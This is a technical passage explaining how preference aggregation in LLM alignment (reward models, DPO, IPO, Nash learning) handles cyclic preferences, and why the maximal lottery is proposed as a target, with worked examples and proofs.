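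Near-duplicates have the same effect. Suppose a developer collects ten responses, eight of them paraphrases of B, and compares all pairs equally often. A then becomes the highest-scoring response, as in the third row of the table. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially relevant to language models, which tend to express the same answer in many slightly different ways.

Changing the candidates can change the result even when there is no cycle. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red ≻ green ≻ blue and three rank blue ≻ red ≻ green. A majority ranks blue first, but red gets 7 Borda points to blue's 6, so a reward model scores red higher. If green is removed, blue wins by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their opinion of red and blue.

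Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed choice of μ solves the problem for IPO, because for every μ there is a preference matrix for which IPO does not rank the Condorcet winner first. In their construction for uniform μ and three responses, the Condorcet winner beats each of the others with probability 0.58, while the runner-up beats the third response with probability 0.92. The Condorcet winner's score is 0.56 and the runner-up's is 0.61. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO makes the runner-up 1.7 times as likely as the Condorcet winner.

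Adapting μ to the preferences helps. If nearly all draws from μ are the Condorcet winner, the winner scores about one half and every other response scores less. When there is no Condorcet winner, Chen and colleagues prove that some μ ranks every member of the Smith set above every response outside it. This doesn't help with the five annotators, whose Smith set contains all three responses. Choosing such a μ also requires knowing the preference matrix, which the developer is trying to learn. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the matrix from earlier comparisons but leave the procedure to future work.

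IPO keeps the correct order under every sampling distribution μ if the responses have a consistent ranking and preferences never weaken as responses get further apart in it. Bradley–Terry preferences meet both conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is the same for every μ if and only if the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Otherwise, DPO's solution depends on μ, even with more data from the same source.

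*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The weights matter only when no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, in which case they determine which comparisons the model gets wrong.

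A reward model can fit some datasets exactly because of how they were built. Pukdee and colleagues show that this happens when, for each prompt, one source generates the preferred response and another independently generates the rejected one. The reward for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. For some of their data, the OLMo 3 developers labelled a large model's responses as preferred and a small model's as rejected, which follows this pattern if the models respond independently. The underlying probabilities of such labels cannot contain a cycle, even if people's preferences among the same responses would.

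A pairwise preference model avoids much of this dependence because it estimates each entry of P separately. Munos and colleagues note that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, how often a pair occurs does not affect its estimated probability. They expect this to help when developers collect data in several rounds, because a preference model can keep what it has learned as the responses change, while a reward model has to be relearned. With limited data, the preference model's estimates will still be less accurate for rare pairs.

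### A small change in the population

Even if the sampling is uniform and the data unlimited, a reward model can react sharply to a small change in who the annotators are. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and three types of people. Each type has an opinion on only one pair and is indifferent between the others:

- type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁;
- type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃;
- type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂.

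If the types are equally common, the result is a symmetric cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3. If type 1 instead makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and each of the others 1/3 + ε/2, each response's probabilities of beating the other two add up to 1 + 3ε/4 for y₁, 1 − 3ε/4 for y₂ and 1 for y₃. For any positive ε, however small, y₁ has the highest reward, so a policy that maximises reward always gives y₁. For any negative ε, it always gives y₂.

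The Nash equilibrium of the preference game instead gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ with probability 1/3 − ε. If ε goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the share of type 1 rises from 32.3% to 34.3%. The probability of y₁ falls from 33.8% to 32.8% at the equilibrium, but from 100% to zero under the reward-maximising policy. Munos and colleagues argue that the near-even mixture better reflects a population with three almost equal groups.

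The KL penalty reduces the contrast. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the same change in the population moves the RLHF policy's probability of y₁ only from 37% to 30%. With τ = 0.01 it falls from 67% to 9%, so the policy is still very sensitive under a weak penalty. The equilibrium can also jump when a majority reverses and breaks the cycle, because a Condorcet winner then receives all the probability. In this example, however, the majorities are far from reversing, and the reward-maximising policy flips only because the three Borda scores are almost equal.

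## Why is the maximal lottery proposed as the target?

When there is a cycle at the top, every individual response loses to another, but there is always at least one mixture of responses that no other response or mixture beats on average. Such a mixture is called a *maximal lottery*. For the five annotators, it gives A with probability 0.2, B with 0.6 and C with 0.2. It therefore favours B, whereas reward models, DPO and IPO all favour C when every pair is compared equally often.

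### From a single response to a mixture

Let p and q be two mixtures. Draw one response from each and ask a randomly chosen judge which is better. The probability that the judge prefers the response from p, minus the probability of the opposite verdict, is the expected margin

pᵀMq = Σ_y Σ_z p(y) M(y, z) q(z).

Mixture p beats q if this number is positive. A maximal lottery is a mixture p for which pᵀMq ≥ 0 whatever q is.

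There are infinitely many mixtures q, but the margin against q is a weighted average of the margins against the individual responses in q. It can only be negative if one of those is negative. The condition therefore reduces to one inequality for each response z:

Σ_y p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0.

A single response satisfies all the inequalities if it wins or ties every comparison. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) proves that such a response exists unless the margins form a generalised rock-paper-scissors matrix, in which every response loses to at least one other. Then only a mixture of responses can satisfy the inequalities. This adds little difficulty for a language model, because its policy is already a mixture.

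The guarantee applies to the mixture as a whole, before the model samples a response. If the model samples A, four of the five annotators would still prefer C.

### Why such a mixture always exists

The existence proof treats the comparison as a *preference game*, in which two players each choose a response, possibly at random. If the first player chooses y and the second chooses z, the first receives M(y, z) and the second receives −M(y, z). A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of mixtures such that neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture.

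A player who copies the opponent's mixture p breaks even on average. In the expected payoff pᵀMp, each pair of different responses y and z appears twice with the same weight p(y)p(z), once with the margin M(y, z) and once with M(z, y) = −M(y, z), so the terms cancel. Neither player can therefore guarantee an expected payoff above zero.

Copying does not show that a player can guarantee *at least* zero, because it requires knowing the opponent's mixture in advance. The missing step is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For any finite game of this kind,

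max_p min_q pᵀMq = min_q max_p pᵀMq.

On the left side, the first player commits to a mixture and the second responds, while on the right side the order is reversed. The responder can always copy the other player's mixture, which makes the margin zero, so the left side is at most zero and the right side is at least zero. Since the two sides are equal, both are zero. Some mixture p therefore has a worst-case margin of zero, which makes it a maximal lottery.

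If both players use a maximal lottery p, neither can gain by switching, because any other mixture q earns qᵀMp = −pᵀMq, which is zero or less. The pair (p, p) is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, if (p, p) is a Nash equilibrium, p must be a maximal lottery, because otherwise some mixture would beat p and a player could gain by switching to it.

### Computing the lottery, and when there is only one

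For a short list of responses, a maximal lottery is the solution of a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

maximise v subject to Σ_y p(y) M(y, z) ≥ v for every z, Σ_y p(y) = 1 and p(y) ≥ 0.

The best v is always zero. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which uses maximal lotteries to rank AI systems, notes that the time needed to compute them grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. For language models, the matrix itself can be too large to build. Fifty candidate responses form only 1,225 pairs, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens, so training has to approach the lottery by sampling responses.

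There can be more than one maximal lottery. If two responses tie exactly and beat everything else, any mixture of the two is maximal. More generally, any mixture of two maximal lotteries is also maximal, so there is either exactly one or infinitely many. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that when there are infinitely many, an arbitrarily small change in the population is enough to leave just one.

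The second case cannot occur when an odd number of judges give strict rankings, because every margin is then an odd number of votes. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that a symmetric zero-sum game has only one equilibrium if all its payoffs between different options are odd integers. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) applies their theorem to games in which every win counts as 1. The theorem also covers the five annotators, whose margins are one, one and three votes.

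Brandl (2016) proves in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a unique maximal lottery gives weight to an odd number of responses. It cannot mix exactly two, for example, because each would have to tie against the mixture, and so they would tie with each other. Moving a little weight from one to the other would then give a second maximal lottery. When there is no Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery therefore mixes at least three responses, unless there are exact ties.

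Brandl also calculates how many responses the lottery can be expected to mix. If the margins are independent random numbers, distributed symmetrically around zero, the lottery is equally likely to mix any set with an odd number of responses. With ten responses, it then mixes five on average, and a Condorcet winner exists only 2% of the time. Preferences in practice should be more orderly. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations, under several models of how voters' opinions are distributed, in which the lottery mixed fewer than four alternatives on average, even with as many as 30 available.

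### The weights in a three-way cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The mixture must not lose to any of the three, so its wins against each must at least match its losses:

- against A: p(C) M(C, A) ≥ p(B) M(A, B);
- against B: p(A) M(A, B) ≥ p(C) M(B, C);
- against C: p(B) M(B, C) ≥ p(A) M(C, A).

All three weights must be positive. If p(A) were zero, for example, the second line would force p(C) to be zero, and the first would then force p(B) to be zero too. All three lines must also hold with equality. The mixture breaks even against itself, so its margins against A, B and C, weighted by p, add up to zero, and none of them is negative. Solving the three equations gives

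p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = M(B, C) : M(C, A) : M(A, B).

Each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the *other two*. For the five annotators the margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which already add up to one, so the lottery is 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. Its chances of winning are

- against A: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.5;
- against B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.5;
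- against C: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The rule also explains the equilibrium in Munos and colleagues' example with three types of people. Each type has an opinion on only one pair, so the margin for that pair equals the type's share of the population. Each response's weight is therefore the share of people who have no opinion about it.

B gets the most weight, even though C has the highest Borda score, because B is the only response that beats C. C's high score comes from its large win over A. Against C, each unit of weight on A lowers the mixture's margin by 0.6 and each unit on B raises it by 0.2, so the mixture needs three times as much B as A to avoid losing to C. B cannot take all the weight because it loses to A, so the mixture includes C to counter A.

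The next table compares this lottery with other policies for the same five annotators. The DPO and IPO policies are computed with equal sampling, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1.

| Policy | Shares of A, B, C (%) | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.4, 6, 93 | 77% | 41% | 50% |
| IPO | 15, 29, 56 | 64% | 46% | 48% |
| Even split | 33, 33, 33 | 57% | 50% | 43% |
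| Favourite of a randomly chosen annotator | 20, 40, 40 | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| Maximal lottery | 20, 60, 20 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

DPO's policy does best against an opponent that gives the three responses equally often, winning 56% of the time on average. The Borda score measures the win rate against this kind of opponent. The maximal lottery wins less often against A than DPO's policy does, but it has the highest worst-case win rate in the table.

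For a cycle involving more responses, a similar formula holds, but a single margin is no longer enough. If the lottery mixes five responses, the weight of each depends on the six margins among the other four. Call those four 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weight is then proportional to the size of

M(1, 2) M(3, 4) − M(1, 3) M(2, 4) + M(1, 4) M(2, 3),

which has one term for each way of splitting the four into two pairs. Mathematicians call this quantity a Pfaffian. There is one for each response left out, and Brandl reports Irving Kaplansky's theorem that a unique lottery mixing all the responses exists exactly when these Pfaffians alternate in sign.

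### One solution under several names

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965. His version counts only who wins each comparison, not by how much, so it would give A, B and C a probability of one third each. In 1984 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied a broader family of rules that includes both Kreweras's version and the one based on margins. The name *maximal lottery* comes from his work.

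Others independently arrived at the maximal lottery or a close variant. Brandl and colleagues list political scientists in 1992, economists in 1993, mathematicians in 1995 and computer scientists in 2010. The computer scientists, Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen, called it the "game theory method" and recommended it for practical elections.

In machine learning, the maximal lottery appeared as the *von Neumann winner* in work on *dueling bandits*, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. For example, a search engine can show a user results from two rankings and observe which ones the user clicks. Earlier algorithms mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped that assumption and looked for a randomised choice that has at least a 50% chance of beating any option.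 Some later reinforcement learning papers call this the *minimax winner*.

Dudík and colleagues also extended the idea from single choices to whole policies. They treated each policy in a finite collection as an option in a much larger game, where the margin between two policies is the average margin between their choices across contexts such as users or search queries. The solution is a probability distribution over policies.

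*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues first posted in 2023, applies the same principle to language models. Its objective is

max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to one from π′, averaged over prompts. If a policy can choose its distribution for each prompt separately, the averaging makes no difference, and the solution is a maximal lottery for every prompt. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it may have to do worse on some of them to do better on others. The existence proof also does not carry over directly, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs. The distribution over policies that Dudík and colleagues use avoids this problem, at the cost of keeping more than one policy.

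### Why Nash learning has the same solution, and what to do about ties

The maximal lottery uses margins as payoffs, while Nash learning uses the probability of winning. If the two probabilities for each pair of responses add up to one, the margin M(y, z) equals 2P(y ≻ z) − 1, so the payoffs in the two games differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The proof by Maura-Rivero and colleagues also covers people who are indifferent between two responses.

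Let S be the matrix of the shares of people who strictly prefer the row response to the column response, and E the matrix of the shares who are indifferent. Everyone either prefers one response, prefers the other or is indifferent, so S + Sᵀ + E = J, where J is a matrix of ones. Substituting for Sᵀ in the margin M = S − Sᵀ gives

M = 2(S + E/2) − J.

For any two mixtures, pᵀJq = 1, because the probabilities in each add up to one. Therefore

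pᵀMq = 2 pᵀ(S + E/2)q − 1.

Doubling a payoff and subtracting one does not change which mixture has the best worst case. The maximal lottery is therefore the solution of the game whose payoff is S + E/2, the probability of winning with each tie counted as half a win.

Counting ties as half affects which lottery is chosen. Suppose 30% of people prefer X to Y, 10% prefer Y to X and 60% don't mind. X is the Condorcet winner, and with ties counted as half it scores 0.6 against Y, so the lottery always gives X. If ties counted for nothing, a response would score zero against itself, X would score 0.3 against Y, and Y would score 0.1 against X. The mixture with the best worst-case score would then give X only a quarter of the time.

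The half-win for ties, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues present as a difference from the original Nash learning objective, is partly in that objective already. Munos and colleagues assume that the two probabilities for each pair add up to one, so a response gets one half against itself. For ties between different responses, the effect depends on how indifferent people answer when they have to choose. If they pick at random, the recorded choices already include the half-wins, and the developer doesn't need to know who was indifferent. If they tend to pick the first response, showing the pair in random order splits their choices evenly between the two.

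This equivalence holds for one prompt, a finite set of responses and no KL penalty, as Halpern and colleagues specify. In practice, developers add the penalty, which moves the equilibrium towards the reference policy.

### What the maximal lottery guarantees

The maximal lottery is proposed as the target because it is the only rule that meets a particular set of conditions, most of which follow easily from its definition. The guarantee that a maximal lottery always exists is not enough to recommend it, since several other rules also produce a mixture.

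The maximal lottery gives no weight to responses outside the Smith set. Suppose a mixture p did. If none of p lies inside the Smith set, every member of the set beats it. Otherwise, let q be the part of p inside the set, rescaled to sum to one. Against q, the inside part of p breaks even and the outside part loses, so q beats p, and p cannot be a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set and so gets all the weight, a property called *Condorcet consistency*.

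The lottery can also leave out members of the Smith set. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, describe 100 delegates choosing between four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. D beats B by 10 but loses to A and C by 80 each. Since D beats B, the Smith set contains all four proposals. The rule for three-way cycles gives A and B probability 1/6 each and C probability 2/3. This mixture beats D by 65 votes on average, so the lottery gives D zero probability.

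*Cloning consistency* means that adding clones of a response does not change the probability of any other response. Clones are responses that are next to each other in every judge's ranking, as exact paraphrases might be. In the five-annotator example, eight paraphrases of B caused a reward model to score A highest. The maximal lottery still gives A and C a probability of 0.2 each, and the paraphrases 0.6 in total.

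*Composition consistency* also requires the clones to divide their share as they would if they were the only candidates. If B has two versions and three of the five annotators prefer the first, the first gets B's whole share of 0.6. If B has three versions that form a cycle with equal margins, each gets 0.2. These guarantees apply only to clones that every annotator ranks together. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the lottery no matter how similar they are.

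*Population consistency*, a form of what voting theorists call reinforcement, requires that if two groups of judges separately choose the same mixture, they also choose it when combined. The maximal lottery satisfies this because the combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a mixture that does not lose to any response in either group does not lose to any in the combined group.

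A stronger version of reinforcement requires the combined group to choose *only* the mixtures on which the two groups agreed. The maximal lottery can fail this when there are ties. If one group has a symmetric cycle and another of equal size has the same cycle in reverse, each chooses the even mixture. In the combined group, every pair is tied, so every mixture is a maximal lottery. The two versions are equivalent whenever the combined group has a unique maximal lottery.

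### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Brandl and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. No deterministic rule can satisfy both. They also prove that the maximal lottery is the only Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies population consistency and cloning consistency, which is weaker than composition consistency.

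Other rules qualify if either condition is dropped. Choosing a random annotator's favourite and the Borda rule are both population consistent but not composition consistent. Cubing every margin before solving the game preserves composition consistency but violates population consistency.

The hard part of the proof is showing that no other rule qualifies. With two responses, the conditions force the rule to follow the majority. With more than two, Brandl and colleagues suppose that some rule returns a mixture that is not a maximal lottery, and use the conditions to construct a range of populations for which the rule must return an even mixture of several responses. Some of these populations have a Condorcet winner, which the rule must also return. The rule would then give two different answers for every population in some region, which the theorem's assumptions forbid.

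The uniqueness theorem assumes that judges have strict rankings and count equally, and that only the share of judges holding each ranking matters. The rule must return at least one mixture, and just one for nearly every population. If it returns two mixtures, it must also return every blend of them. Its output must not jump arbitrarily as the population changes, and with one judge and two responses it must choose the response the judge prefers. The maximal lottery keeps its consistency properties even if individual judges are intransitive, but the theorem covers only strict rankings.

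The theorem also assumes an infinite supply of possible responses. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters and shows that an infinite supply of responses is necessary in that setting. With a finite supply, other rules can satisfy the same conditions, but the mixtures they return are at least approximately maximal. Strictly speaking, a language model with a maximum response length falls under the finite case.

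### A way around Arrow's theorem

A second argument for the maximal lottery starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow required that the collective ranking preserve any unanimous preference and that its order of any two options depend only on how people rank those two. Only rules that copy one person's ranking meet both requirements.

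Brandl and Brandt (2017) apply Arrow's two requirements to mixtures and drop the requirement that collective preferences be transitive. If the rule must also treat everyone equally, exactly one rule remains, under which the group prefers mixture p to mixture q when pᵀMq is positive. The maximal lotteries are the mixtures that the group likes at least as much as every other mixture.

In this setting, independence of other options applies to comparisons between mixtures, not to the probabilities in the final lottery. In the example with five annotators, the lottery is three times as likely to pick B as A. If C is removed, the lottery always picks A, which beats B by three votes to two. The group's preference between A and B has not changed, but the original lottery gave B so much probability because of C. Removing an option that the lottery never picks, such as budget proposal D, does not change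 the lottery.

The theorem requires at least five options and a wide range of possible rankings. It also requires that a person prefer mixture p to mixture q exactly when they are more likely to prefer a random draw from p to one from q than the reverse. Brandl and Brandt derive this condition from Arrow's requirements, equal treatment and some mild assumptions about the shape of people's preferences.

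The condition leaves no room for strength of preference. Someone who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C must be indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, even if they think B is nearly as good as A and C is terrible. It can also make one person's preferences between mixtures cyclic. Take someone who ranks a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, and compare three options:

- c for certain;
- a with probability 0.4 and d with 0.6;
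- b with probability 0.6 and d with 0.4.

The first option beats the second with probability 0.6. The second beats the third with probability 0.4, loses to it with probability 0.36, and otherwise ties. The third beats the first with probability 0.6, which completes a cycle. Brandl and Brandt accept such cycles and argue that choice does not require transitivity, because every closed and convex set of mixtures still contains at least one mixture that the person likes at least as much as any other in the set.

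## How do the payoff and the penalty change the target?

The maximal lottery is the equilibrium of a game in which the payoff is the raw preference probability and neither player is penalized for leaving the reference policy. If developers choose a different payoff, the weights in the mixture change, and the mixture can give weight to responses outside the Smith set. If they add a KL penalty, the equilibrium moves towards the reference policy, and the resulting policy can lose to some responses more than half the time.

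### The same preferences under three payoffs

In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the payoff between the other two. This rule works for any payoff in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The table applies it to the five annotators, with a payoff of zero for a tie.

| Payoff | A over B, B over C (60% each) | C over A (80%) | Equilibrium (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
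| Raw probability, P − 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
| Log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)) | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.18, 0.63, 0.18 |
| Win or lose, +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Raw probabilities and log-odds give similar mixtures here because no majority is extreme. If 99% of annotators preferred C to A, B's weight would be 71% with raw probabilities and 85% with log-odds. A unanimous preference would make the log-odds infinite.

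Using log-odds as the payoff connects the game to RLHF. If preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y over y' are r(y) − r(y'). The opponent's choice then shifts all the first player's payoffs equally, so the best policy maximises reward whatever the opponent plays. The log-odds game is still well defined when no reward model fits, and Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it a natural generalisation of RLHF in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*.

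Win-or-lose payoffs can arise by accident when developers keep only the majority verdict for each pair. A preference model trained on those verdicts learns probabilities near 0 and 1, which turns the raw-probability game into a win-or-lose game.

Ignoring the size of majorities can make everyone worse off. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) gives an example with five voters and nine alternatives, in which the win-or-lose game gives each alternative a probability of 1/9. In every voter's ranking, g, h and i each come directly below one of d, e and f, so moving all the probability from g, h and i to d, e and f would improve every voter's prospects. Among payoffs that are odd, increasing functions of the vote margin, only the margin itself avoids this problem for all numbers of voters and alternatives. However, the margin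 is also among the easiest of these payoffs to manipulate by misreporting preferences.

### Which payoffs keep the guarantees?

Shi and colleagues study a general payoff Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), which the first player gains and the second player loses. Ψ can be almost any function, so the game may no longer be symmetric. The paper analyzes the first player's equilibrium policy. Assuming no exact ties, it gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three guarantees. The second and third results also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

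| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always returns it | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2 |
| In addition, the policy mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Also Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |
| The policy uses only responses in the Smith set | Also Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |

Condorcet consistency requires only that Ψ put wins and losses on the correct sides of a tie. Ψ does not have to be increasing. A learned preference model can therefore misestimate the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it gets the direction of each majority right and scores identical responses at one half.

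When preferences are cyclic, a Condorcet-consistent payoff can still select a response that loses to every other response. Suppose A, B and C form a symmetric cycle with two-thirds majorities, and each beats a fourth response D by 51% to 49%. Let the payoff be the logarithm of the probability of winning, Ψ(t) = log t, which is increasing and therefore Condorcet consistent. If the opponent mixes A, B and C evenly, D earns log 0.49 = −0.71, while A, B and C each earn the average of log 2/3, log 1/2 and log 1/3, which is −0.73. D is therefore the best reply to this mix, and the opponent cannot do better against D than by playing it, so the solution is to return D every time.

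This happens because the logarithm penalises variation, so a steady 49% chance of winning scores higher than an even mix of 67%, 50% and 33%. Squaring the probability rewards variation instead. Suppose there are two symmetric cycles with two-thirds majorities, and every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one by 51% to 49%. With Ψ(t) = t², the first player's average payoff is 0.269 when both players mix evenly over the same cycle, but 0.260 when the first player mixes evenly over the upper cycle and the second over the lower. The first player therefore gains by matching the opponent's cycle, and the solution puts 23% of its weight on the lower cycle, which is outside the Smith set. The solution is still a mixture, as the second condition guarantees.

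The third condition rules out both failures. Subtracting Ψ(1/2) from every payoff does not change the solution, and under this condition it makes the payoff *antisymmetric*, meaning that the payoff for y against y' is minus the payoff for y' against y. The earlier proof for the maximal lottery then applies. Any mixture scores zero against itself, so the solution never scores below zero. A mixture with weight outside the Smith set would score below zero against some mixture inside it, so it cannot be the solution.

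The argument uses only antisymmetry and the fact that a loss has a lower payoff than a tie, so it covers raw probabilities, log-odds, and win-or-lose payoffs of equal size. Payoffs that jump at 1/2 are less restricted. Shi and colleagues show that any fixed reward for a win and any fixed penalty for a loss keep the solution inside the Smith set, even if the penalty is three times the reward.

### When the preference model depends on the order

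Munos and colleagues assume that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one. This is true by definition when P is the share of people who prefer the first response to the second, but not necessarily when P is the output of a neural network that takes the two responses as ordered input. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including the one in Nash learning, do not guarantee it.

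Position bias is the obvious way for it to fail. Xu and colleagues found that position affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments on more than 96% of instructions.

Suppose the developer always shows the policy's response first, and the judge's bias multiplies the first response's odds of winning by 7/3, so that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 70% of the time. In the example with the losing response D, D now has a 69.2% chance of beating each of A, B and C, while each of those three averages only 68.7% against an even mixture of them. The solution is again to return D every time. The bias has the same effect as the logarithm because it raises low probabilities more than high ones.

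A bias that ignores content is less harmful. Suppose a judge picks the first response in half of its verdicts regardless of content and judges fairly in the rest. Every probability P then becomes 0.5 + 0.5P. The equilibrium without a penalty stays the same, but the differences between responses are halved, so noise matters more and a KL penalty has twice the effect. Real judges can be much more biased than this. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates that about 88% of the choices of one judge, Gemma, follow the first position, which leaves little information about the responses.

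The remedy is to query the model in both orders and replace P(y ≻ y') by

½ [P(y ≻ y') + 1 − P(y' ≻ y)].

The average over both orders is antisymmetric by construction. With the 7/3 bias, averaging turns the five annotators' majorities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.58, 0.58 and 0.77, and the equilibrium is about (0.19, 0.61, 0.19), close to the true one. Randomising the order during training, as in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), reduces the bias but does not guarantee that the outputs for the two orders add up to one.

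### Why no payoff matches the spread of opinion

A mixture inside the Smith set may still ignore many people's preferences. If y₁ and y₂ are the only responses and 51% of people prefer y₁, the maximal lottery always returns y₁, whereas a *preference-matching* policy returns it 51% of the time. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the preference-matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Even if a game can produce this proportional representation, that does not settle whether it is desirable.

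A Condorcet-consistent payoff cannot produce it, because Bradley–Terry preferences have a Condorcet winner unless the top rewards are tied. Shi and colleagues prove that giving up Condorcet consistency does not help. Let π* be the target policy, which gives every response a positive probability. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- a response earns the same constant C against itself, whatever the target;
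- for two different responses, the payoff is f(π*(y)/π*(y')), where f is a smooth function;
- neither C nor f depends on the target or on n, the number of possible responses.

The ratio π*(y)/π*(y') is a natural input to the payoff because, under Bradley–Terry preferences, it equals the odds P/(1 − P), which a developer can estimate from comparisons. By the theorem, no payoff with this input makes π* the only solution for every target.

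If π* is the only solution, it must have the same payoff against every response. This must remain true when a little of the target's probability moves from one response to another, so f(x) + x f′(x) must be constant, which means f(x) = a/x + b. Substituting this back gives b = C + (n − 1)a. If a is zero, every payoff is the same and every policy is a solution. Otherwise, f depends on n, which is not allowed under the assumptions.

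A payoff that uses n can succeed, such as one that equals −π*(y')/π*(y) for different responses and n − 1 for a response against itself. But for a language model, n is enormous and the developer does not know it. The theorem also leaves open whether a continuous but non-smooth payoff could work, and it does not cover games with a KL penalty.

### Adding the KL penalty

In the regularised game, each player pays for moving away from the reference policy:

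max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) credits this result to Ye and colleagues. The shared policy is the *regularised equilibrium*.

If the opponent's policy were fixed, the best reply would be the IPO policy with the opponent as the comparison distribution μ. At equilibrium, the opponent is the policy itself, so

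π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((Pπ)(y)/τ),

where (Pπ)(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. The policy appears on both sides, so in general the equation has no closed-form solution.

Uniqueness follows from this equation. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both satisfy it. Taking logarithms gives, for each policy,

(Pπ)(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = a constant.

We subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over y. The constants vanish because both policies sum to one, and the preference terms cancel because P is antisymmetric around one half. This leaves τ[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)] = 0, which is possible only if the two policies are identical.

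For the five annotators, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equation reduces to

log(π(B)/π(A)) = 5π(C) − 1 and log(π(C)/π(A)) = 3 − 5π(B).

The solution is about 0.17 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.39 for C. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of τ and gives the policy's lowest win rate against any single response.

| τ | Shares of A, B, C (%) | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|
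| Very large | 33, 33, 33 | 43% (against C) |
| 1 | 31, 34, 35 | 44% (against C) |
| 0.1 | 17, 44, 39 | 48% (against B) |
| 0.01 | 18, 60, 22 | 49.6% (against B) |
| Approaching 0 | 20, 60, 20 | 50% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, and the small remaining adjustment follows the Borda scores. At τ = 1, the equilibrium is almost the same as the IPO policy with uniform comparisons, which gives 31%, 33% and 36%, and C still has the highest probability. B overtakes C only when τ falls below about 0.14. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. When the payoffs, divided by τ, are close to a difference of rewards, the equilibrium is close to the policy that a reward model would give if each response's reward were its average payoff against the reference policy.

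As τ approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery, provided that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. If there are several maximal lotteries, the penalty makes the equilibrium approach the one closest to the reference policy in KL divergence.

### The payoff still matters under a penalty

The effect of a given τ depends on the scale of the payoff. Using margins instead of probabilities doubles every difference, so τ must double to give the same policy. For probabilities near one half, log-odds differences are about four times as large as probability differences.

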